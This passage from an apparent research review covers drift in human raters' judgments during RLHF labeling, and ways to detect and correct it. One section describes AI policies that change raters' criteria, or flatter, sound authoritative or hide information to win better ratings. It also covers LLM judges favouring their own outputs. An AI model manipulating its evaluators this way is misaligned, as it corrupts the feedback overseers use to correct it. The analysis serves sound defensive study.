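Drifting judgments affect the trained model only if the new labels change the policy, and *Value Drifts* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that they do. It reports that training on two popular preference datasets with three algorithms barely changed models' stances on value-laden topics from those they had after the previous training stage. Style may be easier to change than stances, since Juzek and Ward found that some words became far more common after training that included human preferences. Old labels also dilute new ones. If a company adds a tenth batch to nine others of the same size, a three-point shift in the new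 labels moves the overall average by only 0.3 points.

The last condition is that nothing returns raters to their original standard. Several things could do so. Staff turnover brings in people who have not read thousands of the model's responses, training sessions can remind the remaining raters what the guidelines say, and raters read other things outside work. Turnover may do less to restore the original standard than it used to, because new raters have probably already used chatbots, as nearly all the returning PRISM participants had by 2025.

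The premise about exposure is the weakest of the five because even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Each of the other four has some direct support or a plausible mechanism, though nobody has observed the whole loop in a labeling campaign.

### How far could the loop go?

A simple model shows how much depends on turnover and on the direction of the exposure effect. Let w be the workforce's average weight on style, and w0 its value at the start. In each round, exposure changes the weight by a fraction k, and new raters with weight w0 then replace a fraction d of the workforce:

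w' = (1 − d)(1 + k)w + d·w0

The table gives the style weight as a multiple of its starting value. The values of k and d are invented.

| Round | k = 0.1, no turnover | k = 0.1, d = 0.15 | k = −0.1, d = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.37 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 6.73 | 1.97 | 0.64 |
| Long run | No limit | 2.31 | 0.64 |

Without turnover, the weight raters give the style grows by 10% a round indefinitely. If 15% of raters are replaced each round, the weight levels off at about 2.3 times its starting value. If raters instead tire of the style, so that k is −0.1, the same turnover makes the weight settle at about 0.64 times its starting value. The long-run multiple is d / (1 − (1 − d)(1 + k)), where d is the share of raters replaced each round and k is the proportional change per round in the weight given by raters who stay. This holds only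 if (1 − d)(1 + k) is below 1. With k at 0.1, turnover has to exceed about 9% a round for the weight to level off.

In the earlier example, raters with a style weight of 0.2 preferred response A to response B. B wins the majority once the weight passes 0.5, which is 2.5 times its starting value. Given the multiples above, this happens in the tenth round without turnover but never happens with 15% turnover. Even with that turnover, A's share falls from 57% to 51%.

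A constant k is unrealistic over many rounds. Once nearly every response has the style, raters can't be exposed to much more of it, and pairs that differ in style become rare. In this model, k also covers everything that happens between batches, including training.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, represent training and preferences separately. In each round, users pick favorites from the model's outputs, the developer retrains the model on those favorites, and the users' preferences shift a little toward the new model's average output. Wei and colleagues prove that if the developer trains only on favorites, an item with a large enough initial advantage takes over completely. If the developer mixes in enough data from a fixed source, the system reaches the same final state wherever it began. The fixed data have much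 the same effect as new raters in the simpler model.

In an experiment with an image generator and simulated users, the users initially preferred airplanes, and the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. Replacing 90% of each training batch with ordinary photographs kept the shares of the ten categories roughly equal.

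The demonstration is weak evidence about drift, because its result required almost no change in the simulated preferences. Users who favor airplanes from the start will fill the training data with airplanes even if their taste never changes. Their preferences also moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output in each round, and Wei and colleagues report the same kind of takeover at other speeds. Because the theory assumes that exposure shifts preferences, it can't be evidence that exposure has this effect.

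*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar loop in people's beliefs. In its model, a chatbot learns from its users' opinions, and the users treat its answers as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice. The group converges on a false belief if the product of three numbers is above 1: the number of users, the weight the chatbot gives each user's opinion, and the weight each user gives the chatbot's. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 on both sides are enough.

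Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations from more than 167,000 users. The variety of value-laden ideas in users' messages turned downward when some new GPT versions arrived. But over the whole period, variety rose among users of GPT-3.5 and fell among users of GPT-4. When they followed individual heavy users, only two of six measures showed a significant decline. They call the evidence preliminary, and it concerns what people wrote rather than which responses they preferred.

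### Causing drift and exploiting it

A policy can change raters' criteria as a side effect, or training can favor responses because they change those criteria. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to distinguish the two. In the paper's model, an AI system's actions can change a person's state of mind, which changes how the person evaluates later actions.

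In one example, Bob does not currently want to see conspiracy theories. He would score the first one at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a believer who would score the next one at +100. If the system's objective is to maximize the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, converting him yields a positive total from the third step onward. Bob would object to this before being converted but approve of it afterward.

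Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if the person's way of evaluating things develops differently than it would have without the system. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best under that objective influences the person. A policy can therefore influence someone even if its objective creates no incentive for influence.

A chatbot can cause drift, for example by using lists so often that raters tire of them. An ordinary round of training doesn't reward the chatbot for this, because the reward model stays fixed and later ratings play no part in the objective. A policy could learn to exploit drift only if its objective included later ratings. Suppose a developer trained a policy to maximize its total rating over ten batches, and some style lowered ratings by two points in the first batch but raised them by one point in each of the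 other nine because raters had come to like it. Training would favor the style for its effect on the raters. The developer could check for this by training the policy again on the first batch's ratings alone and seeing whether the style disappears.

A company could create the same incentive outside its training software by trying several training methods and keeping the one with the best ratings at the end of each long campaign. It may then select the method whose models change raters' taste the most.

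Optimizing only one step ahead still leaves some incentive to influence raters, because they read a response before judging it and the response can affect its own rating. Carroll and colleagues suggest that RLHF can therefore favor flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information. These tactics exploit the rater during a single judgment, but they cause drift only if the rater's judgment stays changed afterward.

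Collecting new labels may not reverse a change in raters' criteria. Once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, asking him again produces labels that favor them. Someone has to decide whether to use Bob's earlier or later views, and similarly whether to train on raters' criteria from week one or week ten. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a serious drawback in each. Some reward undesirable influence, while others are so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

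### Training on labels that change over time

Some training methods allow for changing preferences. The best developed for this purpose is non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), which Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, designed to give old labels less weight. It is a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model. NS-DPO minimizes the sum over all labels of:

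−γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(h)

T is the present and t is the time of the label. The quantity h measures how far training has shifted the policy toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The discount γ is between 0 and 1, and values close to 1 give almost the same result as ordinary DPO. With γ at 0.95, weights halve every 13 or 14 time steps, so a label from the latest step has full weight and one from 50 steps earlier has about 8%.

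Discounting makes the result noisier. With 100 equal batches and γ at 0.95, the discounted average of the labels is only about as precise as an unweighted average of 39 batches.

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on simulated drift. In one experiment, they labeled responses with one reward model before a certain date and another after it, then checked whether the trained policy's preferences matched the newer labels. When the change came late and affected most of the labels, NS-DPO's accuracy was up to 20 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO's. In another experiment, they gradually shifted survey opinions from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO was right more than 60% of the time, compared with around 55% for ordinary DPO. The two methods did equally well when there was no drift.

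These changes were much larger than any found in raters. Son and colleagues reported that ordinary DPO kept up with NS-DPO when the old and new labels differed on 70% of the pairs or fewer, although in one dataset it fell behind even at 70% when the change came late. The machine learning experts who relabeled the same pages after four weeks changed about 18% of their labels, and some of that was random error. Discounting would probably make little difference for drift of that size.

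The developer also has to choose γ. Son and colleagues prove their theoretical guarantee using a value that depends on an upper bound on the total change in preferences, which they assume is known. The guaranteed error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it can take 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many for standard methods designed for unchanging preferences.

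*ATLAS* (2026) changes another part of the method by regularly replacing the reference model during training. In a simplified mathematical setting, this lets the policy keep up with drifting preferences, whereas a fixed reference model can hold it back indefinitely. Replacing the reference model could be harmful if the drift is unwanted, because that model also keeps the policy close to its earlier behavior. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) also gives older information less weight, but it deals with changes during a conversation, such as a user changing their mind, rather than changes in raters over a campaign.

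Son and colleagues designed NS-DPO to give the newest labels the most weight because they treat present preferences as the ones that matter most. That makes sense if raters have learned to spot errors or if the public's views have changed. But if raters have become tired, careless or too fond of the model's style, NS-DPO gives the most weight to the most distorted labels.

For example, the share of raters who prefer a flattering response might rise by one point per batch over ten equal batches, from 50% to 59%. If the rise is entirely unwanted drift, the right answer is 50%. Weighting all labels equally gives 54.5%. Discounting older labels with γ = 0.8 gives 56.2%, which is further from the right answer.

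A developer who trusts the early labels more could instead give the newest labels the least weight, which would lower the figure to 52.8%. But raters were still learning the task when they made the early labels, and they were judging responses from an older model, so those labels provide little information about faults that appeared only in later versions.

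## How labeling pipelines detect drift and recalibrate raters

Giving some labels less weight helps only if the developer knows which labels to distrust. Suppose raters choose the longer response 50% of the time early in a campaign and 55% of the time later. The raters may have come to prefer longer responses, or the longer responses may have improved. To find out which, the developer has to compare judgments of the same responses made at different times.

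Most of the available checks come from exam marking:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Control items with expert labels | Raters moving away from the experts' standard, even all together | Changes on questions with no agreed answer |
| Hidden repeats | A rater departing from their own earlier labels | Changes hidden by memory, and errors present from the start |
| Overlap, where several raters label the same new items | One rater moving away from the others | Drift that all the raters share |
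| Trend rescoring, where current raters relabel a sample of old items | A change in the whole workforce's standard | Which individuals changed |
| Fixed pairs from retired models | Shared drift from week to week | Changes in how raters judge the newest model's habits |
| Tests for changing weights | Which features count for more or less | Features that nobody thought to measure |

### Control items and hidden repeats

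*Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020), an article from the American testing nonprofit Center for Assessment, describes how exam organizers check raters. The organizers include responses that experts have already scored in each rater's work. If a rater's agreement with the experts falls below a threshold, the organizers retrain the rater, have someone else rescore the work, or dismiss the rater.

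The difficulty of the control items strongly affects how easily drift can be detected. In the earlier example based on Uto's Rater 6, growing leniency raised a borderline response's chance of passing from 50% to 69%, and a good response's chance from 95% to 98%. With 40 borderline control items, the expected number of passes would rise from 20 to about 28. With 40 good ones, it would rise from 38 to 39, too small a change to notice. However, experts are also most likely to disagree on borderline items.

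Control items work better for questions of fact than for questions of taste, where an expert's answer is just another preference. Raters may also learn to recognize control items that are reused for months, so the company needs to keep adding new ones.

Hidden repeats let a pipeline check a rater's consistency without an expert. For preference labeling, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and in a different session where possible. They also recommend collecting at least 15–20 repeats per rater. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item, so repeating 5% of the items adds 500 labels and $250 to a budget of $5,000.

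The recipe is meant to identify raters whose answers are close to random, and 20 repeats are too few to detect drift. If a rater changes a quarter of their labels, that makes five changes. Even if all five went in the same direction, chance alone would produce this one time in 16. The repeats are also too close together. A repeat 20 items later measures consistency within a session, but detecting drift over a campaign requires repeats weeks apart. A more labor-intensive version of the same scheme has raters relabel 20–30% of the items after one or two weeks.

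### How memory distorts repeats

A rater who remembers a pair may give the same answer again. Suppose raters would match their earlier choices 68% of the time if they judged every pair afresh, but they remember 30% of the pairs and repeat those answers. The observed match rate is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.68, or about 78%. The raters appear to change their minds on 22% of pairs, but would have done so on 32% if they had judged every pair afresh.

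Forgetting can also look like drift. If raters remember 30% of the pairs after an hour and none after two months, their match rate falls from 78% to 68% even though their judgment hasn't changed. Forgetting should produce about as many changes one way as the other, so changes that go mostly one way suggest real drift.

Some raters will also recognize a repeated item and try to be consistent, like the developer in Shankar and colleagues' study who gave grades they no longer agreed with. Longer gaps and less memorable items reduce the problem but don't remove it.

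A company can avoid the problem by never showing a rater the same pair twice. It could generate 800 pairs before the campaign starts, pick 400 at random for the first week, and save the other 400 for week ten. Because the split is random, the two halves are equally difficult on average, so a larger difference in results than chance would explain suggests a change in the raters or their working conditions. However, the company can no longer look at individual labels that changed and ask the rater about them.

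### Overlap and trend rescoring

Many pipelines have two or more people label some of the same items. In exams this is called double scoring. Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* treats double scoring as a measure of consistency and expert-scored responses as an outside reference for accuracy.

Agreement depends only on the differences between raters, so it can miss drift that they share. Overlap between the items that raters label is still necessary for other purposes, such as fitting the many-facet Rasch model.

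Overlapping labels are more informative when the raters started at different times. If new and experienced raters label the same pairs and disagree in a consistent direction, the experienced raters may have drifted. But the new raters may just not know the guidelines yet, so a company would want to compare both groups with experts too.

Trend rescoring compares whole workforces across time. Current raters rescore a sample of old items, and the organizers compare the new scores with the originals. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) shows that the way the organizers choose the sample can make the usual statistics misleading. Donoghue and Sgammato list the common choices: a balanced sample with equal numbers from each score category, a sample in proportion to the original scores, or a mixture.

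An invented example with safety labels shows how a balanced sample can mislead. In January, raters labeled 900 responses safe and 100 unsafe, and some of those labels were close calls or mistakes. If raters relabeled the same responses under exactly the same standard, 30 of the 900 would become unsafe and 30 of the 100 would become safe. There would still be 100 unsafe responses, and 94% of the labels would match.

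Now suppose the company rescores 100 of the safe responses and 100 of the unsafe ones. About 3 of the first group become unsafe and 30 of the second become safe, so the number labeled unsafe falls from 100 to 73, or from 50% of the sample to about 37%. The two rounds of labels agree on only about 83% of responses. The raters seem to have become much more lenient, although nothing has changed. More labels flip in the unsafe group because a larger share of them were doubtful.

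Weighting each group by its share of the original items gives the correct figure of 0.9 × 3.3% + 0.1 × 70%, or 10% unsafe. Donoghue and colleagues warn that reweighting corrects the expected value of a statistic but doesn't guarantee that ordinary significance tests will work. A company that rescored a simple random sample would avoid this problem, but it would need a larger sample to include enough unsafe responses.

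### Fixed pairs and changing weights

For preference labels, the nearest equivalent of old exam papers is a set of response pairs from model versions that are no longer being trained. A developer could set aside several thousand such pairs and mix a few hundred unused ones into every batch. Because the set stays fixed as the model changes, a trend in how raters judge these pairs can't come from improvements in the model.

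Fixed pairs become less useful for detecting drift as a campaign goes on. Suppose the newest model has begun to end every response with a question, and raters are growing tired of it. If no response in the fixed set ends with a question, their irritation won't affect their judgments of those pairs. The company therefore needs to add new pairs from time to time and keep using the old ones for a while, so that the two series overlap.

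A fall in the share choosing one response also doesn't reveal which criterion changed. To find out, a developer can let the weights in a choice model vary with time:

log-odds of choosing the first response = (α + δt) × ΔL + (β + εt) × ΔF

Here ΔL is the difference in log length between the two responses, ΔF is the difference in some other feature, such as the number of lists, and t is the number of weeks since the start. The initial weights are α and β, and δ and ε are their weekly changes. Zamaraeva and colleagues fitted a similar model, without time terms, to open preference datasets.

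If α is 0.5 and δ is 0.03, the weight on length rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in ten weeks. Raters would choose a response twice as long as an otherwise equal one 59% of the time at the start and 64% after ten weeks.

If every weight falls by the same proportion, that suggests raters have become less consistent, perhaps from fatigue. If the weight on length rises while the others hold steady, that suggests their taste has changed. On ordinary batches, that rise could also mean that the model's longer responses have become more useful, so the test is more convincing on fixed pairs.

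The test covers only the features in the formula. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that the raters behind open preference datasets, some of them language models, favored responses containing "rather than" and similar phrases. A company that tracked only length and formatting would have missed this preference. Reading a sample of the pairs on which raters have changed their minds is slow but helps find such features.

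### How many judgments a check needs

In the earlier example, a growing weight on style reduced response A's share of choices from 57.4% to 47.5%. The number of judgments needed in each period to detect a change from p1 to p2 is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size (80% power). The bracket measures how much individual choices vary. For this example:

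n = 7.84 × 0.494 / 0.0098 ≈ 395

So the company needs about 400 independent judgments in each period, which is affordable. They would cost $200 at Ghafouri and colleagues' price. In a campaign the size of the one in *Llama 2*, where an average batch contained about 100,000 comparisons, they would make up about 0.4% of the batch.

Smaller shifts take many more judgments to detect, because halving the size of the shift roughly quadruples the number required. Detecting a shift from 50% to 53% takes about 4,350 judgments per period. A check with 400 judgments would usually miss it, yet in the earlier example of policy training, a shared preference of 53% was enough to turn an even split into a 77% share of the model's responses.

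The judgments also have to be independent, and they aren't when each rater contributes many. If 20 raters make 20 judgments each, and the correlation between any two judgments by the same rater is 0.05, the 400 judgments carry as much information as about 205 independent ones. Having the same raters judge the same pairs again can reduce the number needed. If only 25% of their choices differ between the two periods, and the overall share falls by 9.9 points, about 200 repeated judgments would be enough.

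Detecting drift in one rater is harder than detecting it in the whole workforce. A rater who labels 40 pairs a day would need ten full days in each period to label 400 test pairs. Individual checks can therefore identify large changes, such as carelessness, but subtle drift is usually visible only in the average across raters.

A company that checks every week also has to allow for repeated testing. Ten weekly tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Factories handle this with control charts, which plot a measurement over time between limits that chance will rarely cross. With the usual limits of three standard errors from the baseline, ten weekly points would produce a false alarm less than 3% of the time.

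With 400 judgments a week and a well-established baseline of 57.4%, the three-standard-error limits are 50.0% and 64.8%. A sudden fall to 47.5% would probably cross the lower limit in the first week. If the share fell by one point a week, the expected share would not cross it until the eighth week. A chart of the running sum of weekly deviations from the baseline detects slow drift sooner. After six weeks of the same decline, the expected sum is 21 points, which exceeds its three-standard-error limit of about 18. Neither chart shows why the share moved.

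### An audit of two annotators

Zamaraeva and colleagues' study of "rather than" shows how these checks work in practice and how they can miss something. Two experienced researchers, A1 and A2, each labeled 1,000 uses of the phrase in scientific papers as annoying, legitimate or unclear, in two batches on different days. Each batch contained 40 hidden repeats per annotator, 80 in total for each, which were items from early in the batch shown again later under new identifiers.

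A1 gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats (76%) and A2 to 67 (84%). Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure", and few were to or from "annoying". The changes showed no reliable direction. Judging by the repeats alone, neither annotator had drifted.

The pattern in the rates of "annoying" labels is more complicated. The table covers only uses from 2026 papers. The third column is a separate set that the annotators labeled later, which included the same kind of paper alongside papers written by GPT models.

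| Annotator | First batch | Second batch | Later set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 11.5% | 11.6% | 17.9% |
| A2 | 5.6% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

A2's rate was flat within each batch but nearly doubled from the first to the second. The hidden repeats could not have revealed this jump, because each repeat came from the same batch as its original. To measure it, the researchers would have had to hide items from the first batch in the second.

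The repeats also contained too few annoying uses. At rates of 5.6% to 10.0%, about four to eight of an annotator's 80 repeats would be annoying, so even a doubling of that number would be hard to detect. Drawing more of the repeats from items labeled annoying would help, but the results would need the same reweighting as a balanced rescore.

It isn't clear that A2 drifted. Judging from the numbers of items, chance would produce a jump that large about one time in twenty. A2's rate was also back to 5.0% in the later set, so if the jump was real, it may have reflected A2's mood that day. The annotators labeled the second batch after the analysis of the first, which may have primed them, and the batches contained different items.

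A1 showed the reverse pattern, finding the phrase more annoying with every encounter even though A1's rate was the same in both batches and didn't climb within them. The rate was higher in the later set, which Zamaraeva and colleagues think fits growing sensitivity. All four of A1's complaints about papers from 2019 also came from the second batch. Still, a rater's sense that they have changed is poor evidence of when or how much they changed.

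The researchers shuffled old and new papers together and recalculated their main result within each batch, because drift between batches can't explain a gap within one batch. In the first batch, A1 found none of 143 uses from 2019 annoying, compared with 11.5% of those from 2026. Labeling companies could do the same by always comparing two model versions in the same week, with the same raters.

### An experiment to isolate exposure

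None of these checks can show that reading a model's responses changed how raters judge them. Experienced raters differ from new ones in many ways besides exposure to the model, so a company that wants to isolate the effect of exposure has to assign exposure at random.

One way to detect drift is to divide new hires at random into two groups with the same guidelines, prompts and hours. For ten weeks, one group reads mostly responses from model A, and the other reads mostly responses from model B, which has a different style. Both groups then judge the same test pairs, along with a third group hired that week. The two responses in each pair have the same content, but one is in A's style and the other is in B's.

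The test pairs should include old ones from the start of the campaign and new ones from the current models. Old pairs let the company compare week ten with week one. Ideally, they are split at random, with one half rated in week one and the other in week ten, so that nobody sees a pair twice. New pairs show whether any effect extends to the style that raters are reading now. The company should mix both kinds into the ordinary work in random order, so that tiredness and recently read responses affect them equally.

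Suppose the share choosing A's style comes out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Week 1 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who read mostly A | 60% | 50% |
| Raters who read mostly B | 60% | 57% |
| Raters hired that week | 60% | 60% |

The new raters' share is the same in both weeks, so tastes outside the company have probably not changed. The share fell by 10 points in one veteran group and by 3 in the other. Because veterans were assigned at random to read one model or the other, the 7-point difference between the groups is due to what they read.

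If each group has tired equally of its own model's style, the effects of general experience and exposure can be separated. Experience in general has lowered A's share by 6.5 points, perhaps because the guidelines favor something B does better. Exposure has moved each group 3.5 points away from the style it knows, so A's share has fallen by 6.5 + 3.5 = 10 points among A's readers and 6.5 − 3.5 = 3 points among B's. A company that compared only A's readers with new raters would have attributed all 10 points to exposure.

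The experiment would have to be large, because detecting the difference between 50% and 57% takes about 800 independent judgments per group. If each rater judges 16 test pairs and judgments by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, each group needs about 87 raters. The company would also have to track who quits, since raters who can't stand a style may be the first to leave.

Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment on a single feature, varying how many uses of "rather than" an annotator reads before the scored items begin. This would measure the effect of exposure over hours instead of weeks, but a small research group could run it.

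### What recalibration achieves

The usual remedies for annotator drift are calibration tasks and periodic audits, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a calibration task, raters score items with known answers and review their mistakes before they continue. How often raters need calibration depends on how quickly its effect wears off.

The best evidence comes from essay marking. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, studied 46 experienced raters of an American graduate admissions test, each of whom scored up to 630 essays. Calibration on the first day seemed to remain effective through at least three scoring days. Wendler and colleagues conclude that daily calibration may be unnecessary and that calibrating less often is unlikely to reduce accuracy.

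That is encouraging for labeling companies, because they pay raters for the time spent on calibration. But the raters already knew the test well, the mix of scores differed from ordinary marking, and accuracy may have depended on the type of essay question. Three days is also a small part of a ten-week campaign. Harik and colleagues found that severity estimates were useless or harmful after five or six months, which suggests an upper limit, though their finding concerns statistical corrections instead of training. Raters probably need another calibration session somewhere between a few days and a few months after the last one.

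Telling raters how severe they are is, as far as anyone knows, a weaker remedy, because the comparison in Hoskens and Wilson's feedback study failed. Clearer criteria may help more. The Center for Assessment's article describes a rubric that required a "thorough and accurate explanation" with details that "clearly support the argument". The test's designers changed it to require the relevant concept and two supporting details instead. Revisions of this kind improved agreement by up to 30%. A chatbot rubric could similarly replace "appropriately cautious" with "names the main risk and when to see a doctor". A possible drawback is that raters can no longer give credit for qualities the new wording leaves out.

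Recalibration affects future labels, but the company still has to decide what to do with the old ones. Exam organizers can have new raters rescore a sample of previously scored exams, then adjust scores by the average difference. This makes the two sets of scores comparable but doesn't account for which set was more accurate. If the later raters had become more accurate, the adjustment could move their scores back toward the earlier, less accurate standard.

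Preference labels have no score to adjust, so drift in them can't be corrected that way. A rater who has come to prefer longer responses will have reversed their choices on some pairs but not others. The company can relabel the affected pairs or give them less weight. Measurement Incorporated recommends rescoring the work of raters who do badly on expert-scored responses, and the same approach would suit preference data when the drift is limited to a few people. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest weighting raters by their consistency on hidden repeats, but this would not correct for a rater who has changed their criteria and applies the new ones consistently.

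One drawback of removing a rater is that the pipeline can't detect whether their accuracy later recovers. Mou and colleagues point out this problem in systems that seldom send cases to a person, and suggest sending an occasional case anyway. They also warn that records of a person's accuracy over time could be used to monitor workers, and say companies should restrict the use of these records.

### Raters who use AI or choose at random

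Some changes that look like drift in annotators' judgment may instead come from annotators using AI. In September 2026, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several for using AI to do their work. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. According to an internal document, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors.

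Suppose 20% of the labels in a later batch come from a chatbot that picks the longer response 70% of the time, while people pick it 50% of the time. The longer response is then picked 54% of the time overall. A company might conclude that its raters have come to prefer longer responses, although no person's preferences have changed.

Hidden repeats and overlap would miss raters who paste each pair into a chatbot. Someone who uses the same chatbot both times will get similar answers, and two people who use the same chatbot will agree with each other, so both measures could improve as the labels become less human. A better test is to run the pairs through popular chatbots and look for raters whose labels have suddenly moved much closer to one chatbot's than other raters' labels have. Drift from exposure should be more gradual and affect more people.

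The reviewers who look for AI use at OpenAI's contractors rely on cruder signs, such as repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. One of the internal documents forbids them to use AI detection programs, which it describes as unreliable, or to tell contractors what made them suspicious. The signs are ambiguous in a long campaign because practice makes honest raters faster, as it did on Mechanical Turk, and people who read chatbot text all day may pick up its phrases. If reviewers dismiss such raters by mistake, they change the makeup of the workforce, which can shift the average label again.

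Cox also interviewed a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Hidden repeats would expose the random choices, because a rater who chooses at random will match their earlier labels only about half the time. A rater who deliberately picks the worst response may be perfectly consistent on those repeats, but will score far below chance on control items with an obvious answer.

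These accounts come from four anonymous contractors and are supported by internal documents. They show that the problem exists, but not what share of labels it affects. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

### Is a frozen AI judge a stable reference?

A language model that judges responses doesn't get tired or bored. If a company stores a copy of the model and always uses the same prompt and settings, the model should give the same pair of responses almost the same verdict in week ten as in week one. Growing disagreement between the model and the human raters on new responses might indicate that the humans have drifted.

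The company needs to keep the exact model, because a provider can change the model behind a name and researchers don't always know which version they used. Zamaraeva and colleagues, for instance, report that they called OpenAI's models by name and did not record the dated versions.

A frozen judge model can still be biased, and its bias can grow or shrink as the responses it judges change. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured how much language models favor their own responses. They compared how often a model chose its own response with how often a panel of three other models chose that response. The difference separates favoritism from quality, since a model's own response may be the better one.

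In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own responses 21.6 percentage points more often than the panel did, while the gap for the larger Llama-3.1-70B was only 0.4 points. Part of the bias came from style. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite all the responses in the same engaging style, the smaller model's gap in a similar comparison fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

A company that uses an earlier version of its own chatbot as the judge could mistake a change in the responses for a change in its human raters. Suppose the raters prefer the current policy's responses to a competitor's 60% of the time throughout the campaign. In week one, the judge also chooses the policy's responses 60% of the time, partly because they resemble its own. By week ten, the policy's style has moved away from the judge's, and the judge chooses its responses only 55% of the time. The five-point gap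 makes it look as if the raters have drifted toward the company's model.

A judge from a different model family may be safer, and two judges are better than one. After GPT-6-sol had rated passages for how harshly they treated the rejected option, Zamaraeva and colleagues had a Claude model rate 549 of them again. The two models' ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale about 97% of the time. But agreement between models, like agreement between people, can reflect a shared bias, such as overrating long answers. Chen and colleagues' panel also has this problem, although it matched human choices in 74 of 100 test cases.

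A company can compare an AI judge with human annotators before relying on it. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. The model passes if its labels match the group at least as well as those of one of the annotators, allowing for the model's lower cost. At least one model passed on nine of the paper's ten datasets.

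A judge can pass this test and still be a poor drift detector. If the human annotators have already drifted, a judge can pass because it shares their drift. A judge that passed on January's responses may also fail on June's. To guard against both problems, the company could collect the human labels early in the campaign, then repeat the test with newly hired raters whenever the policy changes substantially. If the judge and the workforce diverge, it is best to have human raters label fixed pairs, which can show which side has changed.

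### What developers disclose

OpenAI's and Meta's published accounts of labeling campaigns, from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), contain only indirect evidence about drift, such as the rising share of near-ties in *Llama 2*, and Lambert's description of Anthropic's early rating scale contains no evidence about it.

None of these accounts shows how often a rater would choose differently if given the same pair months later. Batch-level results mix changes in the raters with changes in the responses. The internal documents that Cox describes concern cheating and do not cover whether OpenAI's contractors see hidden repeats or old pairs. The major developers have therefore largely not disclosed how they measure drift, if they do.

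Public datasets usually lack the records needed to explain drift. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items, reworded items or time data their analysis needed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that timestamps are often available, but that researchers can't count on getting rater identifiers. Records of what raters had read before, how long they had been working and when they took breaks are usually missing. Without them, an outside researcher who found a trend in the labels could not tell whether it came from tired raters or new ones.
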